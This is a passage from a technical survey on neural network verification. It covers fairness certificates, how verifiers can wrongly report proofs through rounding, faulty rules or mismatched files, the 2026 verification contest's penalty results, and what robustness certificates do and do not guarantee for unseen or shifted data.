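*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, provides a local guarantee of this kind. Its method, LCIFR, first trains an encoder, a network that turns a person's data into a list of numbers and places similar people close together. For a given person, a verifier computes a distance within which the encoder places everyone similar, then proves that the classifier's decision stays the same within that distance. The certificate covers that person and everyone similar to them, but not the whole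 population.

Zhang and Sun aim for a guarantee over all inputs without verifying the trained network. They start with very small random weights and use Fairify to prove that this initial network is fair. The proof was easy because an untrained network hardly distinguishes between people, and it took between 2 and 38 minutes for each of their six datasets. During training, they randomly replace some of the protected attributes, with a probability chosen so that updates favouring one group should cancel those favouring another.

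Suppose the loan network's attribute s is coded as −1 or 1 and its weight starts at zero. If s is random, positive and negative updates to that weight are equally likely, so they average zero and the network learns to ignore s.

Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training and LCIFR. The last two columns show how many people in the test set kept the same decision when the protected attribute changed. With Zhang and Sun's method, everyone did:

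| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun | Same decision, ordinary | Same decision, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 83.30% | 83.10% | 83.23% | 96.36% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 89.00% | 88.50% | 88.51% | 84.19% | 99.94% |
| German Credit, gender | 75.50% | 75.00% | 75.00% | 87.00% | 100% |
| COMPAS, race | 72.53% | 66.37% | 67.75% | 90.11% | 100% |
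| Health, gender | 80.70% | 80.90% | 80.70% | 64.10% | 99.10% |
| Law School, gender | 84.41% | 84.40% | 84.40% | 25.60% | 51.10% |

The cost in accuracy was below one percentage point except on COMPAS, and training took only about 2% longer than usual.

Zhang and Sun's argument shows that an update preserves fairness on average, and only approximately, for small steps. This is weaker than their claim that the trained networks are proved fair. A real update uses a limited sample, in which the positive and negative changes rarely cancel exactly. Their formula bounds the probability of a large deviation but doesn't exclude small ones, and even a tiny weight on s can change the decision for someone close enough to the boundary. The argument also assumes that the initial scores are equal, whereas Fairify proves only that the initial decisions are equal.

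A bank that wants a certificate would therefore still have to run a verifier on the trained network. For dependency fairness alone, deleting s before training would be enough. Zhang and Sun didn't compare their method with this option, so their results don't show whether randomising s has any advantage over deleting it.

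## Checking whether a reported proof is correct

A verifier can report a false property as proved, however the network was trained. The argument that the bounding methods are sound assumes exact arithmetic, correct rules, code without bugs and a file that matches the network in use, and any of these assumptions can fail.

### Rounded arithmetic

The proofs are about exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits).

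In exact arithmetic, the loan network approves everyone with s = 0 and savings above zero. If such an applicant has income 1 and savings of 0.00000001, then h1 = 1.00000001 and h2 = 0.99999999, so the margin is 0.00000002 and the network should approve. In single precision, both values round to 1, the margin is 0, and the network refuses, so the program violates a property that holds for the exact formula.

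This error is harmless, since on the bank's scale the applicant has savings of 0.0005. A small change to the formula makes it serious:

```
m = ((16,777,216 + ReLU(h1)) − ReLU(h2)) − 16,777,216
```

In exact arithmetic the large constants cancel, and this is the same network as before. Single-precision numbers, however, are 2 apart just above 16,777,216 and 1 apart just below it. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 or subtracting 0.3 from it leaves it unchanged, so the margin is 0 instead of 0.6. The program refuses everyone whose income and savings add up to at most 1, which is half of the unit square, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic still proves that the program approves this applicant.

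If the program subtracts the large constant before adding the other terms, the margin is about 0.6 again. The result of a rounded sum thus depends on the order of operations, which may differ between processors and software libraries. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing "sound" verifiers therefore have the wrong target, because they bound the full-precision model instead of the deployed program.

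Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit floating-point errors systematically. For a pretrained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved robustness claims made by a complete verifier. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that made a complete verifier give wrong results, and they showed how to hide a backdoor in an existing network by adding a few neurons. Very small changes to the weights defeated their attack.

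Constants as large as the one above are unlikely to appear by accident, so the constructed networks matter most when the bank buys a network from someone it doesn't trust. Jia and Rinard's result for the pretrained network is more worrying for everyone else, because nobody designed that network to mislead a verifier.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the same problem in another kind of certificate, which divides the margin by its maximum rate of change. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3), this gives 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, the correct radius. If rounding makes the margin slightly too high or the rate slightly too low, the certified radius is too large.

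### Wrong rules and wrong files

A mistake in an abstract transformer can do more damage than rounding. Suppose a developer leaves out part of DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable ReLU:

```
correct:   ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l) / (u − l)
wrong:     ReLU(h) ≤ u·h / (u − l)
```

Suppose we try to prove that the network approves everyone with s = 1 and savings of at least 0.08. This is false, because the network refuses everyone with s = 1 and savings up to 0.1. Over the inputs that the property covers, h2 lies in [−0.8, 1.12]. The correct line gives a lower bound of −0.46 on the margin, so the verifier returns "unknown". With the wrong line, the bound is 0.01, and the verifier reports a proof.

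A verifier's code can also implement a correct rule incorrectly. Verifiers are large programs, and many run their calculations in batches on graphics processors, where one wrong index can assign a bound to the wrong neuron.

Finally, the proof may be about a different network from the one in use. Developers often retrain a network after testing it, convert it to another format or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that the loan network approves everyone with s = 1 and savings of at least 0.11. If the bank then rounds the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25, the weight of s changes from 0.2 to 0.25, and the deployed network refuses everyone in that group with savings up to 0.125.

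### Tests with known answers

False proofs are hard to detect on difficult problems because, if no tool can find a counterexample, an incorrect "proved" result looks the same as a correct one.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting the counterexamples. Each network is trained to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and correct, stable answers on most others, so that ordinary attacks miss the planted inputs. A verifier then has to begin its full analysis, and any proof it reports for a planted input is known to be wrong. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and covers convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers with three activation functions. It exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

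Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU networks without training, by translating 100 random 3-SAT formulas much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be true and 50 that can't, so the right verdict for every network is known in advance. The networks have only one hidden layer, so they can't reveal a bug in, say, the handling of convolutions.

A developer can also look for errors without knowing the correct verdict. The tool ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the neurons' values lie within the bounds the verifier computed. In the region with ε = 0.2 around (0.6, 0.3), for example, the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.1 has h2 = 0.7. A verifier that reports that h2 is at most 0.6 there has a bug. This check needs little computation, but it only catches errors that a sample happens to reveal.

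### Wrong answers at the 2026 competition

At the 2026 verification contest, the 150-point penalty for one wrong answer cancelled out 15 correct ones. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list the penalties under the title "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Penalties | Problems concerned |
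|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentences, the rest in 16 other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentences, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentences, 4 in three other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers include penalties for reporting a violation with a counterexample that failed the organisers' check, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. In the sentence set, 662 properties are false and Agate was penalised 661 times, so it probably gave the right verdicts there with invalid counterexamples. Some of its other penalties were for wrong verdicts. It had 15 penalties on the electricity-grid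 problems, where α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of the 15 were for properties that hold.

The single penalty for α,β-CROWN was probably not for a false proof either. No tool settled that problem, so the organisers had no valid counterexample that could refute a proof. The eight SoundnessBench penalties for NeuralSAT are more suspicious, because other tools found valid counterexamples to all eight properties. NeuralSAT either reported false proofs or submitted invalid counterexamples, and the table doesn't show which.

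The table also misses false proofs that no other tool refuted. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and answers "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, because nobody produced a counterexample to those properties. On the image generators they credited it with nine, one more than α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck. Guessing "unsat" raises a tool's expected score under these rules whenever the chance of being refuted is below one in sixteen.

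The choice of problems also affects how often false proofs are detected. One set of photographs includes some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound tools. The vision-transformer set excludes such images, and its designers warn that it may not reveal soundness problems.

In the contest's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 of the planted counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and the plain attack in SuperSimple found none. Five tools each proved 14 properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, only some of the set's properties have a planted counterexample, so a reported proof is not in itself a sign of a bug. The organisers plan to explore using known answers to score such sets, which would expose a false proof even if no competitor finds the counterexample.

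### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a counterexample to violate the conditions by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because it enlarges the set of allowed inputs. For example, the loan network approves everyone with s = 1 and savings of at least 0.10004, with a smallest margin of 0.00008. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit as a counterexample an applicant with savings of 0.09994, whom the network refuses. The organisers would then have had to accept both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

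In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and checked the output. If the output met its conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and could be used to penalise tools that had reported a proof. If the output missed them by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its 10 points, but no other tool was penalised.

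Contradictory answers can therefore still both score. For the property above, reporting an applicant with savings of exactly 0.10004 earns the points even though the network approves, because the margin of 0.00008 is close enough to zero. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also a rounded computation, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on numerical details. Using the same software for every check makes the contest's results reproducible but doesn't make them valid for every other program that runs the network.

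The stricter rule may explain some of the penalties. NeuralSAT's 2025 and 2026 entries list the same version of its code, so its developers had apparently not adapted it to the change.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval then always contains the exact value. For the loan formula with the large constants and the applicant at (0.6, 0.3), this gives:

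```
16,777,216 + 0.9        in [16,777,216, 16,777,218]
subtract 0.3            in [16,777,215, 16,777,218]
subtract 16,777,216     in [−1, 2]
```

The interval includes both the exact margin of 0.6 and the 0 that the deployed program computes, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown". But if the verifier subtracts the constants in a different order, it gets a narrow interval around 0.6, which is sound for the exact network but wrong for the program. To cover the program too, the verifier must use the program's number format and order of operations, or allow for the largest error that any order could cause. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in both the network and the verifier, accurately or conservatively.

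For ordinary networks, the extra width is usually tiny compared with a margin such as 0.15. The bigger drawback is the loss of speed and convenience, because graphics processors and their standard libraries are built for fast arithmetic and often don't let the user control the rounding or the order of operations. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its calculations on ordinary processors. PyRAT competed on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on a machine with one in 2026.

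### Proving the rules

Developers traditionally prove by hand that a new abstract transformer is sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that automates this proof. The developer writes the transformer's rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, separately from the code that runs them. The rules for DeepPoly take about 20 lines.

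A rule must be sound for every possible network, which is the main difficulty. Describing a general network as a graph in which every neuron may connect to every other would take about 100 million connections for 10,000 neurons, far too many for a logic solver. ProveSound instead builds a *symbolic* network, a small network fragment whose weights, values and bounds are all variables. It represents any part of a network to which the rule could apply. The solver then looks for values that satisfy the rule's assumptions but violate its conclusion. If none exist, the rule is sound for networks with any number of layers.

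For the faulty ReLU line above, a solver could give the developer the counterexample l = −0.8, u = 1.12 and h = 1.12. The ReLU's output is then 1.12, but the supposed upper bound is only 0.65.

Someone first has to express the method in ConstraintFlow, and the proof covers only what they wrote there. Singh and colleagues separate the mathematics from the implementation because existing verifier libraries are too complicated to analyse directly. A proved rule can therefore still run in faulty code. The rules also concern real numbers, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors.

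### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its reasoning, so that a much smaller program can check it. The user then only has to trust the checker. For the loan network at ε = 0.27, the proof by cases needs very little information:

```
case h2 ≥ 0:   m = 2·x2       2 × (x2 ≥ 0.03)                     gives m ≥ 0.06
case h2 < 0:   m = x1 + x2    1 × (x1 ≥ 0.33) + 1 × (x2 ≥ 0.03)   gives m ≥ 0.36
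```

The proof file contains the split on h2 and the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover everyone, that no multiplier is negative and that each sum contradicts m ≤ 0. It can use exact fractions, such as 3/100 for 0.03, so its arithmetic has no rounding errors. The verifier can find the multipliers by any method, including a fast, inexact search on a graphics processor, because a bad multiplier only makes the check fail.

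Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues used it to add proof output to Marabou. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs.

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. The file needs an entry for every case, and branch and bound can examine more than 200,000 cases for one property. In a deep network, the proof must also justify the range of every neuron that a ReLU bound relies on, and exact fractions grow longer with each layer. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the contest. Even a checked proof applies only to the exact network in the file, so the user still has to account for rounding in the deployed program.

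### What to do with a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate can check it in this order, beginning with the steps that take the least work:

1. Get the network file, the property file, the verifier's name and version, and its settings. Compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the network file with that of the deployed network, and check that both prepare their inputs in the same way.
2. Read the property for mistakes such as reversed or contradictory conditions, then run the deployed network on a few inputs from the region.
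3. Search for counterexamples with a strong attack, using the deployed program on its real hardware. A single valid one refutes the certificate.
4. Ask for the lower bound on the margin as well as the verdict. If it is close to zero, repeat the analysis with outward rounding and an allowance for the deployed program's own errors.
5. Run a second verifier with separate code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the library auto_LiRPA, so they could share a bug, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.
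6. If the verifier can produce a proof, run an independent checker on it. If it can't, find out how the same version performed on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU.

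## What a proof says about a prediction on unseen data

Suppose a certificate has passed all of these checks, so the bank knows that the property is the intended one, the proof is correct and the network in the file is the one in use. A new customer then applies for a loan, and the network approves it. This customer is unseen data, an input that arrives after deployment and whose correct answer nobody knows yet. The bank wants to know whether it can rely on this approval.

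Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, claim that earlier research used abstract representations to verify properties like robustness and fairness, but not to judge whether an output on unseen data can be trusted. Their example is a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements with an accuracy of 77%. The accuracy doesn't show whether the network's answer for a new patient is right.

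They cite eleven works, all of which appeared in earlier sections. Eight are Albarghouthi's textbook, the verifiers AI2, DeepPoly, Reluplex and Marabou, the 2017 search method by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, Sotoudeh and Thakur's abstract neural networks, and the theorem by Zi Wang and colleagues on interval approximation. The other three are about fairness: Libra, its improved version by Mazzucato and Urban, and Fairify, which Rajan co-wrote.

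The claim fairly describes the aim of these works, since none is meant to predict whether a single answer is right. But their proofs do apply to unseen data, because a proof over a set of inputs holds for every input in the set, including those nobody has seen. How much a proof helps with the new customer depends on whether the customer's data is in that set and on what the postcondition requires.

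### Constant answers and correct answers

A local robustness certificate covers a ball around a known input. In the loan network, an L∞ ball with ε = 0.05 covers 1% of the unit square of incomes and savings. With 20 inputs, as in German Credit, a ball of the same radius covers 10^−20 of the input space, and a billion such balls would cover at most a hundred-billionth of it. Real customers cluster, so the balls would cover a larger share of them, but most new customers would probably still fall outside every ball.

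The bank can avoid this problem by running a verifier on each new customer, but the usual robustness property refers to the correct class y, which the bank doesn't know. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the correct class in their definition of local robustness, but they define the maximal safe radius by the network's own prediction. The bank can use only the second definition after deployment. A proof based on it shows that the prediction stays the same for inputs near the customer's, but doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

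We can't tell from the safe radius whether a decision is correct. Suppose a second network computes −m wherever the loan network computes m. It makes the opposite decision for every applicant whose margin is not exactly zero. Both networks have the same decision boundary, so each of these applicants has the same safe radius under both, even though one of the two decisions must be wrong.

In practice, certified predictions might still be right more often than others, since difficult inputs often lie close to a decision boundary. Certified accuracy can't confirm this, because it counts the predictions that are certified and correct but not those that are certified and wrong. The results that Ladner and colleagues give for three of the contest's networks only allow a range:

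| Data and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct among certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 80.0% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 45.3% to 100% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 32.1% to 100% |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 16.46% of the images. If the verifier certified that the network's answer stays constant around each of these images, correct answers would make up 66.04 / (66.04 + 16.46), or 80.0%, of certified predictions. If it certified none of them, the share would be 100%. The lower figure is below the network's ordinary accuracy, so these results don't show that a certificate makes a prediction more likely to be right. Developers could find the exact share by running the verifier on the misclassified test images too.

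A second certified network may not help much in checking a prediction by the first. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared the main certified training methods under equal conditions and found that the resulting networks make many of the same mistakes.

Fairness certificates have the same limitation, since a network may approve a customer for both values of s even though the customer can't repay. A network that approves everyone is perfectly fair and has an unlimited safe radius, but it would be wrong about roughly 30% of the customers in German Credit.

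### A large radius far from the data

It's tempting to read a large safe radius as a sign that the network is on familiar ground. The loan network with s = 0 is a simple counterexample:

```
at (0.6, 0.3):   m = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6    safe radius = 0.3
at (5, 3):       m = 8 − 2     = 6      safe radius = 3
```

In both cases the nearest refusal is at savings of 0, so the radius equals the savings. On the bank's scale, the point (5, 3) stands for an income of 1,000,000 and savings of 150,000. This is far outside the data, yet its radius is ten times that of the familiar applicant. If the network converts its two scores into probabilities, it assigns approval a probability of 65% for the familiar applicant and 99.8% for the unfamiliar one.

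A typing error can produce inputs like this. The network refuses the applicant with s = 1, income 0.6 and savings 0.05. If a clerk adds a zero to both amounts, the input becomes income 6 and savings 0.5, and the network approves. The safe radius of this mistaken approval is 0.4, larger than that of the ordinary applicant at (0.6, 0.3).

Other ReLU networks can show the same effect. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a last piece and stays there. From then on the margin changes at a constant rate, and unless that rate is zero, one class's lead grows without limit. The safe radius grows too, because there is an upper limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere in the network's input space.

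The bank can catch the typing error by checking that each input is within its normal range, but this check misses unusual combinations of normal values. Suppose no earlier applicant had both a very low income and very high savings. At income 0.1 and savings 0.9, with s = 0, the safe radius is at least 0.5, again larger than at (0.6, 0.3).

### Certified accuracy as an estimate

A bank could also argue from averages. If a network has a certified accuracy of 80% on a test set, about 80% of new predictions should be both correct and robust. This is a statistical estimate, although each certificate behind it is a proof. For a share p measured on n test inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

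```
1.96 · √( p·(1 − p) / n )
```

At p = 80%, this is about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs and 7.8 points for 100. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, it is 0.9 points. The formula assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, and that nobody used them to choose the network or its settings.

A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used in development and the data met in use, breaks the first assumption. In the loan network with s = 0 and ε = 0.05, an approval is robust exactly when savings are above 0.05, since negative amounts can't occur. If the share of applicants with savings above t is (1 − t)², as in the section on fairness, 90% of applicants get a robust approval. If a recession reduces savings so that the share becomes (1 − t)¹⁰, only 60% do, although the network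 and every proof about it are unchanged.

The contest's traffic-sign networks show how large the effect can be with real data. Their designers trained them on German signs and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only sign types found in the German data. According to Ladner and colleagues, one network classified 96.45% of the German signs correctly, 88.17% of the Belgian and 81.50% of the Chinese. The other scored 95.28%, 87.78% and 83.90%. Certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so the first network's certified accuracy on the Chinese signs couldn't be above 81.50%, whatever it was on the German ones.

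Even without a shift, the estimate is about the average input. It doesn't tell the bank whether this customer is among the 80%.

### Properties that do cover unseen inputs

A property over a whole region, like those for ACAS Xu, avoids several of these problems. It covers new inputs in the region, and it needs no labels because the postcondition excludes advisories that the engineers know to be wrong there. For instance, when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the proof rules out "clear of conflict", though it doesn't show which of the other four advisories is best.

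Sometimes the designers can specify the correct answer. One set of contest problems includes learned indexes, networks that predict where a database stores a record. Because the positions are known, the property can pair each interval of inputs with the interval where the answers must lie. A proof then shows that the prediction error stays within a fixed limit for every input covered, even one that nobody has looked up. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this set, which also covers networks that estimate the size of database queries and choose the quality of streamed video. In the electricity-grid problems, the designers don't list the correct answer but can test the network's solution against physical equations, such as the balance of power at each point in the grid.

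The bank has no such list or equation for whether a customer will repay, but it can use a fairness proof over a region for future applicants. If the proof covers savings between 0.125 and 1, the bank only has to check that a new applicant's savings are in that range to know the proof applies.

### Networks that can abstain

A useful network can't be robust around every input, so Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give it an extra answer, "abstain", for inputs near a decision boundary. They call a network globally robust if it meets this condition:

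```
for all x, x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε:
    class(x) = class(x'),  or the network abstains on at least one of them
```

To build such a network, they compute for each class i the highest rate Ki at which its score can change with the input. If j is the class with the highest score, the extra answer gets the score:

```
abstain = max over all other classes i of ( yi + (Ki + Kj)·ε )
```

Within a distance ε of an input, the winning class's score can fall by at most Kj·ε, and another class's score can rise by at most Ki·ε. If the winning score is higher than the "abstain" score, no other class can score higher than the winner within that distance. The network therefore returns either a certified prediction or an abstention for every new input.

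Leino and colleagues also describe a tighter version that directly bounds how fast the margin changes. In the loan network, the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of L∞ distance. At ε = 0.05, the network would answer only for margins above 0.1 or below −0.1. With s = 1, it would approve applicants with savings above 0.15, refuse those with savings below 0.05 and abstain in between. Two applicants with opposite decisions would then differ by more than 0.1 in savings, which is twice ε.

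The rates are the same for all inputs, so they need computing only once. Leino and colleagues get an upper bound on them by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change. For ordinary networks this product is far too large to be useful, but training with the "abstain" answer keeps it small. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. Two earlier methods for certified training took 5.8 and 2,516 seconds, and randomised smoothing, a statistical method, took more than ten hours.

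For changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line distance, the CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of the images correctly and certified 58.4% as both correct and robust. It abstained on the other 18.6% even though its first choice was right. It misclassified the remaining 23.0%, and the result doesn't show how many of these mistakes were certified. By the same calculation as before, between 71.7% and 100% of its certified answers were correct.

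Leino and colleagues write that the network would ideally abstain only on inputs unlike real data, but their construction does not ensure this. An abstention means that the input is close to a decision boundary, which can happen with ordinary customers. At (5, 3), the loan network's margin of 6 is far above the threshold of 0.1, so it would approve the loan rather than abstain.

A later paper, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), keeps the original network and presents VHAGaR, a tool that computes the smallest confidence above which a given change can't alter the prediction for any input. For the loan network and ε = 0.05, this is a margin of 0.1, or a probability of 52.5%. VHAGaR tightens a lower and an upper bound on this value, so it can stop early and return a range. Sampling methods gave values about three times too low because they missed some confident predictions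 that a small change could reverse.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the same idea to robustness and fairness. It uses binary search, starting at a confidence of 0.5, to find the lowest safe value to the nearest 0.05. On a German Credit network, every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.75 was robust, whatever the distance between the two inputs. Taken literally, this means the network never reaches that confidence for both classes, since two such inputs would violate the property. In a fairness test, a network was fair above a confidence of 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and the range between was undecided. According to the paper, a network with low confidence everywhere passes such a test trivially.

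These tools have mostly handled small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that global robustness verifiers were limited to tens of neurons, while local verifiers handle thousands. It introduces a zonotope method that outperforms the earlier global verifiers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a relation between two runs of a network and splits undecided cases, as local verifiers do. Faster tools will extend the guarantee to larger networks, but they will still prove only that the answer is stable.

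### Specifications of realistic shifts

Fog, snow and a change of camera alter many pixels at once, so a small ball around an image doesn't contain the result. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, describe such changes with a generative network, which they train on pairs of original and altered images. It produced the slanted digits in the contest problems mentioned earlier. For an image x, the set of altered images is:

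```
S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) :  ‖z‖ ≤ δ }
```

G is the generator, and z is a short list of numbers that determines how G alters the image x. The networks μ and σ give a typical z for x and the spread around it, and δ limits how far z can move from that typical value. The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network whose input is z.

Most image generators end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Linear bounds on a sigmoid are often too loose for a proof, so when they produce a spurious counterexample, the method adds tighter bounds around that point and tries again. For one pair of networks on slanted digits, this raised the average provable δ from 0.104 with DeepPoly alone to 0.157.

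Wu and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified images for each kind of shift and counted how many they could certify within 20 minutes each. The classifiers had ordinary training. These are some of the results:

| Images | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
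| Digits | slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The columns show how quickly the guarantees disappear as a shift gets stronger. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because each generator has its own scale for δ. A δ of 0.2 may be a large slant but only a slight change in brightness.

Training for the expected shift raised both accuracy on shifted images and the share of images that could be certified. The ordinary digit classifier was right on 97.9% of normal test images but only 71.6% of slanted ones, and Wu and colleagues could certify 62.4% of its correctly classified images at δ = 0.1. A classifier trained on images altered by a model of the shift was right on 96.5% of slanted images, with 86.6% certified. This only works if the developers know which shift to expect. Accuracy was a poor guide to how many images could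 be certified. A third classifier was right on 78.7% of slanted images, more than the ordinary one, but only 37.0% of its correctly classified images could be certified.

How far such a proof applies to real fog or handwriting depends on the generator. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, if training goes well, a generated image probably lies within some small distance β of each real altered image. The real image usually still isn't in the set S(x), so a strict guarantee would also have to cover a ball of radius β around every generated image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice and want people to inspect the generated images and counterexamples. A counterexample can reveal a weakness in the classifier or an unrealistic image from the generator.

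At the 2026 contest, six tools solved all 72 problems with slanted digits, finding 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, so verifying a small classifier against one learned shift is no longer difficult. It is harder to obtain a generator that captures the shift that will occur in use, which requires examples of that shift, such as photographs of the same street at different times of day. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same framework and still lists the small size of the classifiers and the quality of the generator as its main limitations.

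### Certified networks under natural shifts

The word "robust" can make a certificate sound broader than it is. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) quote a draft international standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". The standard's examples include attacks and unseen, biased and invalid inputs. They distinguish robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to accidental corruption, such as rain or a bad signal. Researchers mostly use proofs for attacks and collections of corrupted test images for accidental corruption.

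Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, combined the two by computing certificates for corrupted images. They used randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If pA is the probability of this answer, pB that of the runner-up and σ the strength of the noise, the answer provably stays the same within a radius of:

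```
(σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, while 70% and 30% give 0.26. A corruption that makes predictions on the noisy copies differ more often can therefore shrink the radius considerably without changing the final prediction. The method estimates the probabilities by sampling, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from abstract domains.

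Sun and colleagues tested three ways of training such classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They measured the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. The classifiers performed fairly well on fine-grained corruptions such as noise and pixelation. On corruptions that affect large areas of the image, such as fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, the average radius fell by up to 54% at the highest severity.

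Other classifiers, trained to resist corruption but without certificates, still did well on the images, so the images were still recognisable. Sun and colleagues suspected that the certified classifiers had learned to handle fine-grained noise at the expense of broader changes. They confirmed this by adding wave patterns of equal strength to the images. For all three training methods, the average radius was high when the waves were fine but stayed below 0.3 when they were broad. Training on images with a wider mix of such changes raised the average radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 18.3% compared with other methods.

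A certificate for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image. But the average measured on clear images, which developers usually publish, did not hold for foggy images.

These results may not fully apply to networks trained with interval bounds. Mao and colleagues studied such networks and concluded that certified training "has the potential to improve" performance on data outside the training distribution. Sun and colleagues' measurements are a reason to test for that improvement under each expected kind of shift before relying on it.

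Bounds can also address unfamiliar inputs more directly, by proving that a network is *not* confident anywhere in a region around them. In 2020, Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein used interval bounds to train image classifiers whose confidence stays provably low in small balls around unfamiliar images. The loan network would fail such a test, because its margin is at least 5.8 everywhere within an L∞ distance of 0.1 around (5, 3), which gives approval a probability above 99%. The bank could retrain it with examples like (5, 3), but the new proofs would again cover only the neighbourhoods of the unfamiliar inputs that the bank chose to include.

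## Judging single predictions after deployment

A certificate can show how stable the loan approval is, but the bank still has to decide whether to rely on that approval. Several methods assess each new prediction without needing the correct answer. Some of them use shapes from abstract domains to enclose only what the network computed on familiar data, instead of everything it could compute.

### DeepInfer's data preconditions

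DeepInfer, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, uses the weights of a trained network to derive conditions on its inputs, called data preconditions. It treats violations of these conditions as a warning sign.

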